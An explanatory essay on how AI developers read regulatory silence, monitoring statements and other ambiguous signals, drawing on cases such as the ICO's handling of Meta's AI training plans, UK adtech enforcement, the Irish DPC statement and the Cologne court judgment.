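# Regulatory Silence and Ambiguous Signals in the Governance of AI

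## What regulators signal when they do not make a rule

In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paused a plan to train generative AI models on its British users' posts at the request of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 13 September, after Meta had made it simpler for users to object, the ICO (2024) said that it had "not provided regulatory approval for the processing" and that it would "monitor the situation". Meta went ahead with the plan, and in *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) it described the outcome of its talks with the regulator as "clarity and certainty".

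Regulators often respond to new AI systems without making a rule. A regulator is a public body whose job is to make firms obey a particular body of law, and which has some powers to inspect and punish them. It may have no rule that fits a new system and no ruling to offer. It may then keep quiet, promise to watch, decline to act for now or hint that it will act later, and the developer has to work out what that permits. A signal is anything a regulator says, does or omits from which a developer infers what the regulator will tolerate. A developer relies on a signal when it acts on it and expects the regulator to honour it. Much of the trouble in this field comes from developers relying on signals that don't justify it.

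### Laws, guidance, investigations and penalties

A legislature passes laws, which bind everyone within their scope, and the courts have the final say on what they mean. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. The regulator is unlikely to take action against a firm that follows its guidance, but a judge can interpret the law differently. An investigation examines whether a particular firm has broken the law. It often begins with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, and can end without any action. A regulator imposes a penalty, typically a fine, only after deciding that the firm broke the law, and the firm can usually challenge the penalty in court.

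Most disputes over AI and regulatory signals arise under a handful of regimes. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal basis, and the posts and photographs that developers use to train models are often personal data. Each member state has its own data protection authority. When a company operates in several member states, the authority where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. Meta's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other authorities can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the authorities settles disputes. Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it on its own.

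The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Several bodies share enforcement of the Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The duties had already applied for a year by then.

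In the United States, federal oversight of frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability) is largely voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

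Legal duties specific to frontier models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes adding state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. These recommendations are not currently legally binding on developers.

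### Why regulators leave some breaches alone

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose which suspected breaches to pursue. It exists because no regulator has the staff to pursue them all. For example, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

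Regulators also have difficulty establishing the facts, and with AI this difficulty is severe. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, records complaints from several federal regulators that they could not tell whether "black box" systems complied with the law. It also quotes the researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies lacked the authority to make firms keep their data, code and models or to subpoena them, and lacked the technical ability to audit them. These accounts date from 2023 and 2024. The European regulatory powers described above fill part of the gap for general-purpose models, but only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to use them.

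Much of the rest depends on politics. In the executive order of June 2026, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Without changing any statute, the same order told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws, including the main federal statute against computer hacking, against people who use AI to break into computers.

American courts generally defer to an agency's decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because the agency has to weigh its chances of success and the best use of its money. European data protection authorities have less discretion. The GDPR requires them to investigate complaints to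 an appropriate extent, though they keep considerable choice over the remedy.

A developer cannot tell from a lack of enforcement alone whether a regulator considers a practice lawful. The regulator may consider it lawful, may consider it unlawful but not worth a case, or may not have examined it yet.

### The signals

Regulatory silence means that a regulator knows of a practice and has power over it, yet neither acts nor states a view. A monitoring statement is a regulator's announcement that it is watching a practice, without approving or prohibiting it. A no-action letter is a written statement that a regulator or its staff does not intend to act against particular conduct, given the facts described. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a firm tests a product under agreed conditions, sometimes with relief from penalties. Announced leniency is a general promise not to enforce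 a rule, or to enforce it gently, for a period. An informal warning is a threat of action, made outside any formal procedure.

| Signal | Who speaks | To whom | Can the regulator withdraw it? | Does it bind the regulator, courts or other authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody | Nobody | There is nothing to withdraw | None of them |
| Monitoring statement | The regulator, often through a senior official | The public, including the firm | Yes | None of them |
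| No-action letter | Usually the regulator's staff | The firm that asked | Yes | The regulator, more by custom than by law; not courts or other authorities |
| Sandbox admission | The authority that runs the scheme | The admitted firm | Yes, on the scheme's terms | The authority, as far as the terms grant relief; not courts hearing private claims; other authorities only if they take part |
| Announced leniency | The regulator, sometimes a minister | Every firm under the rule | Usually, and it often lapses on a set date | The regulator, mostly through the embarrassment of going back on it; not courts or other authorities |
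| Informal warning | An official, in a speech, briefing or private letter | One firm or a whole industry | Yes, often by letting it drop | None of them |

Even the no-action letter, the firmest of these signals, is weaker than it looks. The best-known issuer is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, its staff typically state that they would not recommend enforcement against the requester on the facts in the request, and they reserve the right to change their position. The staff are promising only what they would recommend, and the Commission decides whether to sue. In practice, firms have had good reason to trust the letters. Carlton Fields' *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance*, a law firm bulletin, notes that the staff had withdrawn only a very small proportion of them.

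There are exceptions to the bleak last column. English courts will sometimes hold a public body to a promise that was clear and unqualified, which gives officials a reason to qualify what they say. But a regulator can make promises only for itself. Under the GDPR, individuals can sue for compensation whatever the authority thinks of their case, and a firm that is safe under one statute may be exposed under another. In January 2026, the Commission still had no power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexually explicit images linked to the AI tool Grok, as Help Net Security reported.

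An informal warning has the opposite weakness, in that it obliges nobody to follow through. On 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The remark is a notable signal because, as Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not before raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. But it was still an answer at a press briefing, with no finding against any company and no deadline.

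### Vague rules, unclear enforcement and no rule

Developers complain of "regulatory uncertainty" in at least three situations that have little in common.

Sometimes the rule itself is vague. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data without consent where it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Meta relied on that provision in Britain. Competent lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether training a generative model passes the test, because they can weigh the two sides differently.

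Companies may be uncertain about how a rule will be enforced even when the rule itself is clear. A frontier developer in California that has published no safety framework has clearly broken SB 53, but it cannot know whether or how soon the state will pursue the breach, or whether a first offence will bring a fine or a warning. Providers of general-purpose models in Europe were in a similar position for a year. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

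Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. At the federal level, Trump's June 2026 order says that its section on frontier models may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company that releases a powerful model without outside testing may be reckless, but no rule requires that testing, so a regulator who stays silent is not failing to enforce one. General law still applies, including the hacking statute that the same order made a priority.

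What a developer can infer from a regulator's inaction depends on whether the rule is vague, clear or missing. If the rule is vague, a regulator that knows the facts and does nothing may well read the rule as the developer does, so its inaction is weak evidence that the conduct is lawful. If the rule is clear, inaction is evidence only of how likely punishment is, and that can change with a new government or bad publicity. If there is no rule, the developer can't infer the regulator's view from inaction, because the regulator had nothing to enforce. Guidance or a court judgment can clarify a vague rule, and a regulator can publish its enforcement priorities for a clear one, but only a legislature, or a body it has authorized, can fill a gap in the law.

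### Accidental and deliberate ambiguity

Some ambiguity is accidental, as when the regulator lacks staff or evidence, two authorities disagree, the legislature is partway through amending the statute, or a sentence is badly drafted. Ambiguity is deliberate when the regulator could state its view or intentions but chooses to leave them unclear. It might want to keep its options open, avoid a political fight, or prevent firms from going right up to a stated limit.

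Regulatory silence that comes from honest indecision should be classed as accidental, because the official has no settled view to conceal. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in frontier AI that can leave officials undecided in this way, since lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

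To infer whether a regulator is being silent or vague on purpose, outsiders can ask whether it had the power, facts and staff to be clear at the time. They can also look at how it answered a direct question, since "we will not comment" suggests a deliberate choice more than "we do not know yet" does. A regulator that is exact about everything except the point firms most want to know is probably being vague on purpose. Officials sometimes state the reason in strategy papers, minutes or testimony. If the regulator gets the staff and evidence it lacked and still does not clarify its position, its silence is less likely to be accidental.

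The September accord at the White House looks deliberate by these standards. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the text gives no date or triggering event. The drafters could have named either without more evidence or staff. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read the passage as a way to keep a tougher federal regime possible.

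Regnier's warning is harder to interpret. He was exact about the Commission's powers but did not say what would count as an extreme case, and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Both omissions suggest that the silence was deliberate. Yet according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Without that information, it was in no position to say which incidents would justify a recall. Ignorance and caution probably both played a part, and what the Commission does once it has its answers will be better evidence than what its spokesman said in September.

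## Silence: what follows when a regulator does nothing

Inaction counts as regulatory silence only if the regulator knows of a practice, has legal power over it, and has neither acted nor stated a view. In November 2026, the European Commission still lacked the facts about incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and was asking the companies for them, so it was not silent in this sense.

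A regulator is silent about a practice only if it knows the facts on which the practice's legality depends. If a developer trains a model on medical records bought from a broker and no regulator hears of it, the lack of a response is not silence in this sense. The developer can learn nothing from it, because it knows that it told nobody. Partial knowledge is harder to classify. A data protection authority may know that a company trains models on text from the web without knowing that the text includes posts from health forums. Its silence then covers web scraping in general but not the use of health data.

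A regulator that lacks staff can still be silent, because power here means legal authority, not capacity. The shortage does affect how strong the silence is as evidence. It can also mean that the regulator does not know of the practice, for instance because nobody has read the complaint describing it, and in that case its inaction is not silence. The Commission lacked legal authority over general-purpose models before August 2026, so its inaction up to that date was not silence either.

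An official who refuses to comment on a possible investigation gives no view of the practice in question. The regulator may be doing nothing, or it may be investigating out of public view, and a developer usually can't tell which. The refusal is informative only if the regulator doesn't respond this way to every such question. If it normally denies false rumours, for example, its refusal to deny one is good evidence that an investigation is under way.

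### Inaction in American courts

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading American case on agency inaction, concerns people who wanted an agency to act on lethal injection drugs, not firms hoping an agency won't act. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge federal agencies in court, even for failing to act, unless the matter is "committed to agency discretion by law". The U.S. Supreme Court held that this exception covers cases in which the agency's statute gives judges no meaningful standard for assessing its choice, and presumed that refusals to enforce fall within it. Its reasons included that agencies need to set priorities, that an agency refusing to act generally uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, and that such a refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

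Congress can rebut the presumption by putting enforcement guidelines in a statute. The Court's example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and must sue if there is probable cause. In a footnote, the Court left open whether courts could review a refusal based solely on the agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abdicating the agency's duties. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption was contrary to the rule of law. He would have had courts review refusals to enforce but defer to the agency when nothing suggested that it had abused its discretion.

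Forty years later, the limits are still unclear. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) points out that the Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but has also suggested that agencies cannot adopt policies that abdicate enforcement.

*Heckler* does not protect a firm that the agency left alone. The agency can change its mind, and its choice not to act does not stop others with legal standing from suing, as Dowd notes in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a short summary of the case.

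*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012) reached the Supreme Court after two former drug company "detailers" sued for overtime. Detailers visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe the company's products. Federal law requires employers to pay overtime but exempts "outside salesmen", and drug companies had treated detailers as exempt for decades. The Department of Labor, which enforces the law, had never brought a case against the industry over detailers. Then, in a 2009 brief for another lawsuit, it announced that they were not exempt.

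The company won by five votes to four. The majority refused to defer to the department's new reading because doing so would have imposed potentially massive liability for conduct well before the department announced that reading. The department's "very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction" made the risk of unfair surprise acute. The majority accepted that agencies often decline to enforce for reasons unrelated to whether they think someone broke the law. But about 90,000 people held these jobs, and their work was well known and had not materially changed for decades, so the majority saw no plausible explanation for the department's inaction other than acquiescence.

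Because of its silence, the department lost the deference that courts then usually gave to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. The silence did not give the company a defence, because the majority still had to interpret the law for itself and could have decided that detailers were entitled to overtime. Agencies are now entitled to less deference, since the Court later held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* that judges must first exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation and may defer only if a regulation is genuinely ambiguous.

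AI developers would also struggle to show facts like the drug industry's. Their systems change within months, outsiders often can't see the training data, and no American frontier AI law is old enough for an enforcer's inaction to count as lengthy.

### Assurances and deadlines in EU law

EU courts protect a person's "legitimate expectations" only when an authority has given that person precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, and silence is not an assurance. A developer that trained models on personal data for three years without hearing an objection therefore can't rely on that silence to stop the authority from acting in the fourth. It might argue for a smaller fine, because the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, but that argument would not make the training lawful.

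A legislature can decide in advance that silence means consent. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, does this for many of the authorisations that service businesses need from national authorities. If the authority does not respond within the set period, the law treats the authorisation as granted. The authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the complexity of the issue justifies it, and must give the applicant its reasons before the original period ends. The authority must also acknowledge each application and, where the rule applies, state in the acknowledgement that silence will count as approval. Member states may make different arrangements where overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justify them.

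Under tacit approval, a business applies for permission to do something, and the permission is granted if the authority does not respond by a deadline. A company that trains an AI model has usually filed no application, because no law requires one, so there is no deadline after which silence becomes permission. Writing to the regulator unprompted would not create one, but it might still be worth doing because it would establish that the regulator knew what the company was doing.

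There is also a good reason not to extend tacit approval to the most capable AI models. An overworked authority would approve dangerous systems by missing its deadlines, and the public-interest exception exists for such cases.

### How much silence proves

Even when a regulator's silence is not binding, it can be evidence of what the regulator thinks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

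Suppose a developer starts out believing that there is a 30% chance that the regulator objects to a practice. A year then passes in silence. If the regulator does not object, silence is very likely, say 95%, with the other 5% covering the chance that it publishes an approval or some other comment. If it does object, the probability of silence depends on how quickly it usually acts. For a slow regulator that would stay silent for the year with probability 60%, the calculation is:

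P(objects, given silence) = (0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 21%

The table repeats the calculation for a faster regulator and for one with hardly any staff.

| Regulator | Chance of a silent year if it objects | Chance that it objects, before the year | Chance that it objects, after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 30% | about 8% |
| Slow | 60% | 30% | about 21% |
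| Barely staffed | 90% | 30% | about 29% |

A year of silence should reassure the developer considerably if it comes from the fast regulator, but almost not at all if it comes from the barely staffed one, which would probably have stayed silent either way.

These inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*, a law firm's analysis, reports that Britain's ICO formally investigated only 2% of the personal data breach reports it received in 2025/26. It closed 91% with informal advice and 7% with no further action. Many breaches are minor, so these figures can't fill in the table. But they suggest that the lack of a formal investigation is weak evidence that the ICO has no objection. Informal advice can also mislead competitors, who may see no public action and assume that the ICO has said nothing to anyone.

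A second silent year usually adds less evidence than the first, because the two years are rarely independent. A shortage of staff that kept the regulator silent in the first year will probably do so in the second. Applying the formula again would lower the estimate for the slow regulator from 21% to about 15%, which is too large a drop unless the years are independent. Silence is more informative after an event that would normally prompt an objecting regulator to speak, such as a detailed complaint, a scandal in the press or a direct question from the developer.

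Even a low estimate, such as an 8% chance that the regulator objects, covers only the regulator's current view. The chance that the practice is unlawful may be different, because a court may disagree with the regulator and a new head of the regulator may disagree with the old one.

### Britain's online advertising auctions

The ICO's handling of online advertising since 2019 shows that a regulator can be inactive without being silent. The ICO said early on that it thought common industry practices were unlawful, so companies knew its view of the law but had to guess whether it would act.

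The practices are part of real-time bidding, the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a website visitor sees. While the page loads, its publisher sends potential advertisers a bid request describing the advertising space and the visitor. The request can include the visitor's location, the sites they have looked at and a health condition they have searched for. Advertisers bid within milliseconds, and although only one wins, hundreds of companies may receive the data.

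In September 2018 the campaigners Jim Killock, Michael Veale and Johnny Ryan complained to the ICO about real-time bidding auctions. The ICO largely agreed with them in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding*, published in June 2019. It found that companies were using cookies to collect personal data without the consent the law requires, and processing sensitive data, on matters such as health, religion and politics, without explicit consent. Thousands of organisations were handling billions of bid requests in the UK each week.

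The ICO nevertheless described the report as neither guidance nor a legally binding decision. It expected companies to adjust their practices and planned a further review in six months, though it said only that the review "may" happen. It said it was moving carefully because the market was extremely complex, many smaller publishers were financially fragile, some of the industry's own reforms might gain momentum, and it wanted to see how companies reacted to each step.

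Much of the industry carried on as before. Digiday's *‘We expect to see change’*, a trade press article from the week of the report, said many companies were flouting the law because stricter compliance might reduce their advertising revenue. The trade body IAB UK worked with the ICO during the six months and drew up commitments for itself and its members. Google announced it would remove content categories, which label the subject of a page, from the bid requests its exchange sent to buyers. Digiday's *UK’s data regulator again warns ad tech over GDPR compliance* covered these developments and reported that people who had attended an event with the ICO expected enforcement in the new year. The ICO declined to comment.

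When the six months ended on 20 December 2019, the ICO published a blog post. According to Baker McKenzie's *ICO publishes adtech update*, the ICO again concluded that some of what was happening appeared to be unlawful. A month later, in *Adtech*, Simon McDougall (2020), the ICO's executive director for technology and innovation, welcomed the promises from Google and IAB UK. But he found the industry's legal justifications insufficient and said that some companies had their "heads firmly in the sand". He wrote that formal action might be necessary and that those who had ignored the ICO "must now prepare" for it to use its wider powers.

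Readers drew opposite conclusions from his article. Mondaq's *UK ICO To Begin Formal Enforcement Action Against The Adtech Industry* treated it as the end of a grace period. In *Our views on the latest announcements from the ICO* (2020), Damon Reeve, chief executive of the advertising company Ozone, said that he had expected "a slightly firmer position" and that the article lacked substance. It did not change Ozone's plans.

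Reeve was closer to the truth. On 7 May 2020 the ICO paused the investigation, citing the pandemic and the need to reassess its priorities and resources. The News Media Association's *ICO Pauses Adtech Investigation* (2020) quotes a spokesman saying that the ICO did not want to put "undue pressure on any industry" but that its concerns remained. Decision Marketing's *‘Chicken’ ICO kicks adtech investigation into long grass* reports dismay among campaigners, some of whom had expected the decision for months.

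The ICO also closed the complaint from Killock and Veale. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that Killock runs, threatened legal action over the ICO's failure to act, as ITPro reported in *ICO restarts AdTech probe following threats of legal action*. In the Open Rights Group's *ICO investigates adtech without ORG complaint*, Killock argued that closing a complaint while still investigating the industry let the ICO avoid its duty to keep complainants informed and resolve their complaints. This objection is serious because the GDPR requires the regulator to investigate complaints.

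The investigation resumed in January 2021. McDougall's statement, which WiredGov published as *Adtech investigation resumes* (2021), made the ICO's view of the law clear. He said that the auctions required people's explicit consent, "which is not happening right now". He promised audits and publication of the final findings, but warned that the ICO could not always give regular updates because the work was sensitive. IAB UK (2021), the industry's own trade body, did not claim that the pause had been an approval, and acknowledged that the ICO had made clear at the time that the industry had more to do.

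The ICO did not complete its audits of data management platforms, which connect advertisers and publishers, until 2024. It then began investigating several of them. According to Slaughter and May's *The ICO’s cookie focus is extending to ad tech*, the ICO also cited its 2019 report when it reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent. The ICO's list of publications, *Our work on online tracking*, includes the 2019 report and a 2021 opinion on new advertising proposals but no final findings on real-time bidding.

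The ICO's 2025 *Online tracking strategy* reported that 30% of the top 100 websites were still setting advertising cookies without consent or after the user had refused. Companies told the ICO that they wanted to change but would lose revenue to competitors if they did so alone. The ICO called this a "first mover disadvantage" and accepted that it would persist unless the ICO acted. Its years of inaction had in effect put companies that obeyed the law at a disadvantage.

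The 30% figure came from a review of individual websites that the ICO was already expanding. By January 2025 it had examined the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them, and it announced that it would extend the review to the top 1,000 (ICO, 2025). In its latest tests, 992 of the 1,000 passed, according to SCL's *ICO issues online tracking strategy update* (2026). This suggests that writing to named companies and then testing their websites achieved more than the general finding of 2019. The tests cover cookies and consent banners, but not what companies do with the data once it enters an auction. SCL also reported that the ICO had closed its investigations into the data management platforms without further action, after seeing "significant positive improvements".

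The 2020 pause was therefore not a sign that companies' auctions were lawful, although a company that expected to escape punishment was probably right, at least for several years. The consumer group Which? told the ICO that the fairest way to treat companies that follow the rules was to enforce more effectively and consistently, "not to enforce less".

In May 2026 the ICO recommended that the government drop the legal requirement for consent for some low-risk advertising, such as advertisements matched to the page a person is reading (*Our advice to government on potential changes to online advertising rules*, 2026). The existing rules still apply. Companies that had waited seven years for the law to soften would gain little from the change, because the ICO wants to keep the consent requirement for the intrusive tracking and profiling it criticised in 2019.

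## “We will monitor”: statements that neither approve nor forbid

When a regulator announces that it is monitoring a practice, the developer knows that the regulator has noticed the practice, but not what the regulator thinks of it or what would make the regulator act.

A monitoring statement can be worse news than silence. A regulator with no concerns has little reason to announce anything, so a company that learns a regulator is watching it should usually raise its estimate of the risk. If the regulator had earlier asked the company to stop and now lets it restart with only a promise to watch, the company should usually lower its estimate, because the regulator has become either less concerned or less willing to press its concerns. Developers therefore need to compare a monitoring statement with what the regulator was doing before.

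### What the words can mean

Regulators can say "we will monitor" for different reasons. One has examined the practice, found nothing it wants to stop, and left itself free to act later out of habit. Another is undecided, perhaps because the rule is vague. A third is gathering evidence and may use the company's answers in a case against it. Some regulators lack the staff or technical skill to do more, and promising to monitor takes almost no effort. Others mean the statement as a warning and hope the company will change its conduct without a formal order.

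A company can go ahead if its regulator has no objection, but if the regulator is building a case against it, it should probably stop, or at least get its risk assessments in order. A few details in the wording help tell these situations apart.

A deadline makes a regulator's later inaction more informative. If the regulator promises a decision by March and hasn't made one by April, something has changed, and the company can ask what. Often, though, the company must submit something by a certain date while the regulator can take as long as it likes to respond.

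A required report shows that the regulator wants evidence and expects somebody to read it. The report's weakness is that the company writes it, but it puts the company's claims on record, so the regulator can later hold the company to them.

Some regulators name a condition, such as a working form through which users can object. The company then knows what is likely to cause trouble, but it can't infer that meeting the condition makes the practice lawful unless the regulator says so.

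An express denial of approval matters mostly in court. English and EU courts protect only clear, unconditional assurances, so a company that has read "we have not approved this" will struggle to argue that it relied on an approval. The company can infer very little from the denial about whether the regulator objects, because a regulator that is content with a practice may still add a denial on its lawyers' advice.

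### The ICO and Meta

In May 2024 Meta announced it would rely on "legitimate interests" to use people's information for AI development. In June the privacy group noyb complained to data protection authorities in 11 EU countries, and on 14 June Meta announced a pause. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, said the ICO was pleased that Meta had responded to its request to "pause and review" the British plan. He promised to keep monitoring "major developers of generative AI, including Meta", to review their safeguards. Meta had just paused its plan, so it had no reason to read this promise as permission.

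On 15 July the Open Rights Group complained to the ICO on behalf of five Meta users. According to its *ICO fails UK Meta users*, the group asked for a full investigation, a legally binding decision to prevent Meta from processing the data of more than 50 million people without consent, and a ban on using personal data for undefined "artificial intelligence technology" unless people had opted in. The group had received no reply when Meta announced on 13 September that it would resume.

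The ICO's statement that day was more specific than the one in June. Almond said the ICO expected any organisation that trains generative AI on its users' information to be open about how it uses the data, put safeguards in place before training starts, and offer a clear and simple way to object. He said the monitoring would take place over the coming weeks, when Meta would inform users and begin training. He also said the ICO had not given approval and left it to Meta to "ensure and demonstrate ongoing compliance". But he set no deadline, did not publicly ask for a report, and did not say whether legitimate interests were a sufficient legal basis for the training, which was the main point in dispute.

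Meta said it had engaged "positively" with the ICO and, in its own announcement, that the result was "clarity and certainty". That was accurate if Meta meant that it could start without the ICO stopping it that month, but not if it meant that the legal question was closed. The ICO's denial on the same day makes it hard for Meta to argue later that it was misled.

The Open Rights Group objected that the ICO had in effect allowed Meta to go ahead, whatever it said about approval. Its legal and policy officer, Mariano delli Santi, accused the ICO of siding with Meta's commercial interests by failing to act on the complaint. He has a point about the practical effect, since the ICO had asked Meta to stop, Meta had stopped, and the ICO then dropped the request after Meta made objecting simpler and gave users longer to do it. The group also noted that Meta had widened the plan to include users'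 comments.

The ICO answered the complaint on 25 September. In *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*, its head of public affairs, O'Callaghan (2024), wrote that the ICO had "taken note" of the complaint to inform its work, repeated that it had not approved the processing, and offered a meeting. He added that because of Meta's earlier changes, "we are confident in our ongoing regulatory approach".

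O'Callaghan neither announced an investigation nor rejected the complaint. He expressed confidence in the ICO's own approach, not in Meta's compliance, but he based that confidence on changes Meta had made. This suggests that the ICO had no objection strong enough to act on. Meta could reasonably conclude that a British fine was unlikely soon. The complainants still did not know whether the ICO thought the training was lawful.

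### Ireland's statement of May 2025

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead authority in the EU, published its statement about eight months after the ICO's. Meta had told the DPC of its plan in March 2024 and paused it in June after the DPC raised concerns. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for a formal opinion on AI models. The board's opinion of December 2024 gave authorities general criteria for assessing such training but did not rule on Meta. Meta then revised its documents and set a start date of 27 May 2025.

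The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, listed what Meta had done in response to recommendations the DPC made after hearing from the other authorities. Meta had notified users in 2024 and 2025, made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps, and given people longer notice. It had also updated its filters, its measures for removing identifying details and its risk assessments. The DPC required a report on how well these safeguards worked, "expected in October 2025", and said it was actively monitoring the objection forms.

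So the statement had a named condition, a required report and a date. The DPC did not say that the training was lawful but, unlike the ICO, it did not deny having approved it either.

Journalists interpreted the statement differently. For the news service Agence Europe, Stieffatre treated it as approval, at least in the headline, *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*. In *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog*, Kroet of Euronews instead stressed that Meta remained under scrutiny and had to report back. She also noted that in April several authorities, including those of Belgium, the Netherlands and the German state of Hamburg, had warned users to object if they didn't want Meta to use their public posts.

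### The Cologne judgment

The statement appeared the night before a court hearing. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop the training. Judges decide such requests quickly, on a cursory review of the evidence. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction on 23 May. It published its reasons on 27 May, and Meta began training the same day.

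The most detailed criticism of the case is *AI hot mess*, by Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Pesch objects that the judges gave undue weight to a one-page press release that contained no legal reasoning and cited no provision of the GDPR. By her account, they said at the hearing that they would probably have to agree with the DPC's assessment. Yet they knew that the DPC had not finished. In paragraph 104 of the judgment, they noted that it had "bislang" ("so far") not prohibited the training because it wanted to watch the consequences first.

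Pesch was not at the hearing. She relies on two people who were, one on the plaintiff's side and one an independent observer, and reports that their accounts were consistent. The official minutes can't settle the matter, because they cover a six-hour hearing in three pages and leave out what the participants argued. Her criticism of the word in paragraph 104 doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because the word is in the published judgment.

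Pesch also finds the timing of the DPC's statement suspicious, but she has no evidence that the DPC coordinated with Meta, and the timing has an ordinary explanation. Meta was due to start six days later, and users needed to know how to object. In her own timeline, she describes the press release as saying that Meta could lawfully train its models if it took certain measures, which the DPC had not written. The judges' reading is easier to understand if even a hostile specialist could read the statement this way.

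She also criticizes the judges' own reasoning, arguing that they assessed the risks without considering what Meta would use the models for, and that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model family Meta was training. They also allowed Meta to rely on legitimate interests for especially sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, although the GDPR does not list this as a ground for processing such data.

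The law firm Freshfields thinks the court got it right. Its *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) explains how the judges applied the usual three-part test for legitimate interests. They found that developing generative AI was a legitimate aim, that Meta needed the data to pursue it, and that users' rights did not outweigh it because an average user could easily object and had six weeks to do so. They held that the stricter rules did not apply to sensitive posts users had published about themselves, because those users had made the information public. For sensitive posts about other people, they drew on the EU Court of Justice's case law on search engines and held that the person concerned must request removal.

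This is a reasoned argument, and it doesn't depend on the DPC. Freshfields weakens it a little by adding that the judges' reasoning "aligns with" the assessments of the authorities, including the DPC, which had published no finding that the training complied with the GDPR. Pesch's objection about sensitive data is harder to answer. The exemption for information that people publish about themselves doesn't cover what their friends post about them. The analogy with search engines is also open to challenge, because a search engine can remove a link far more easily than a developer can remove a fact from a trained model.

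The law firm Taylor Wessing told other companies that the judgment strengthened their position but was no "free pass". Meta had persuaded the judges that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data, and it had told users about its plans in June 2024. A company that had done neither couldn't expect the same result.

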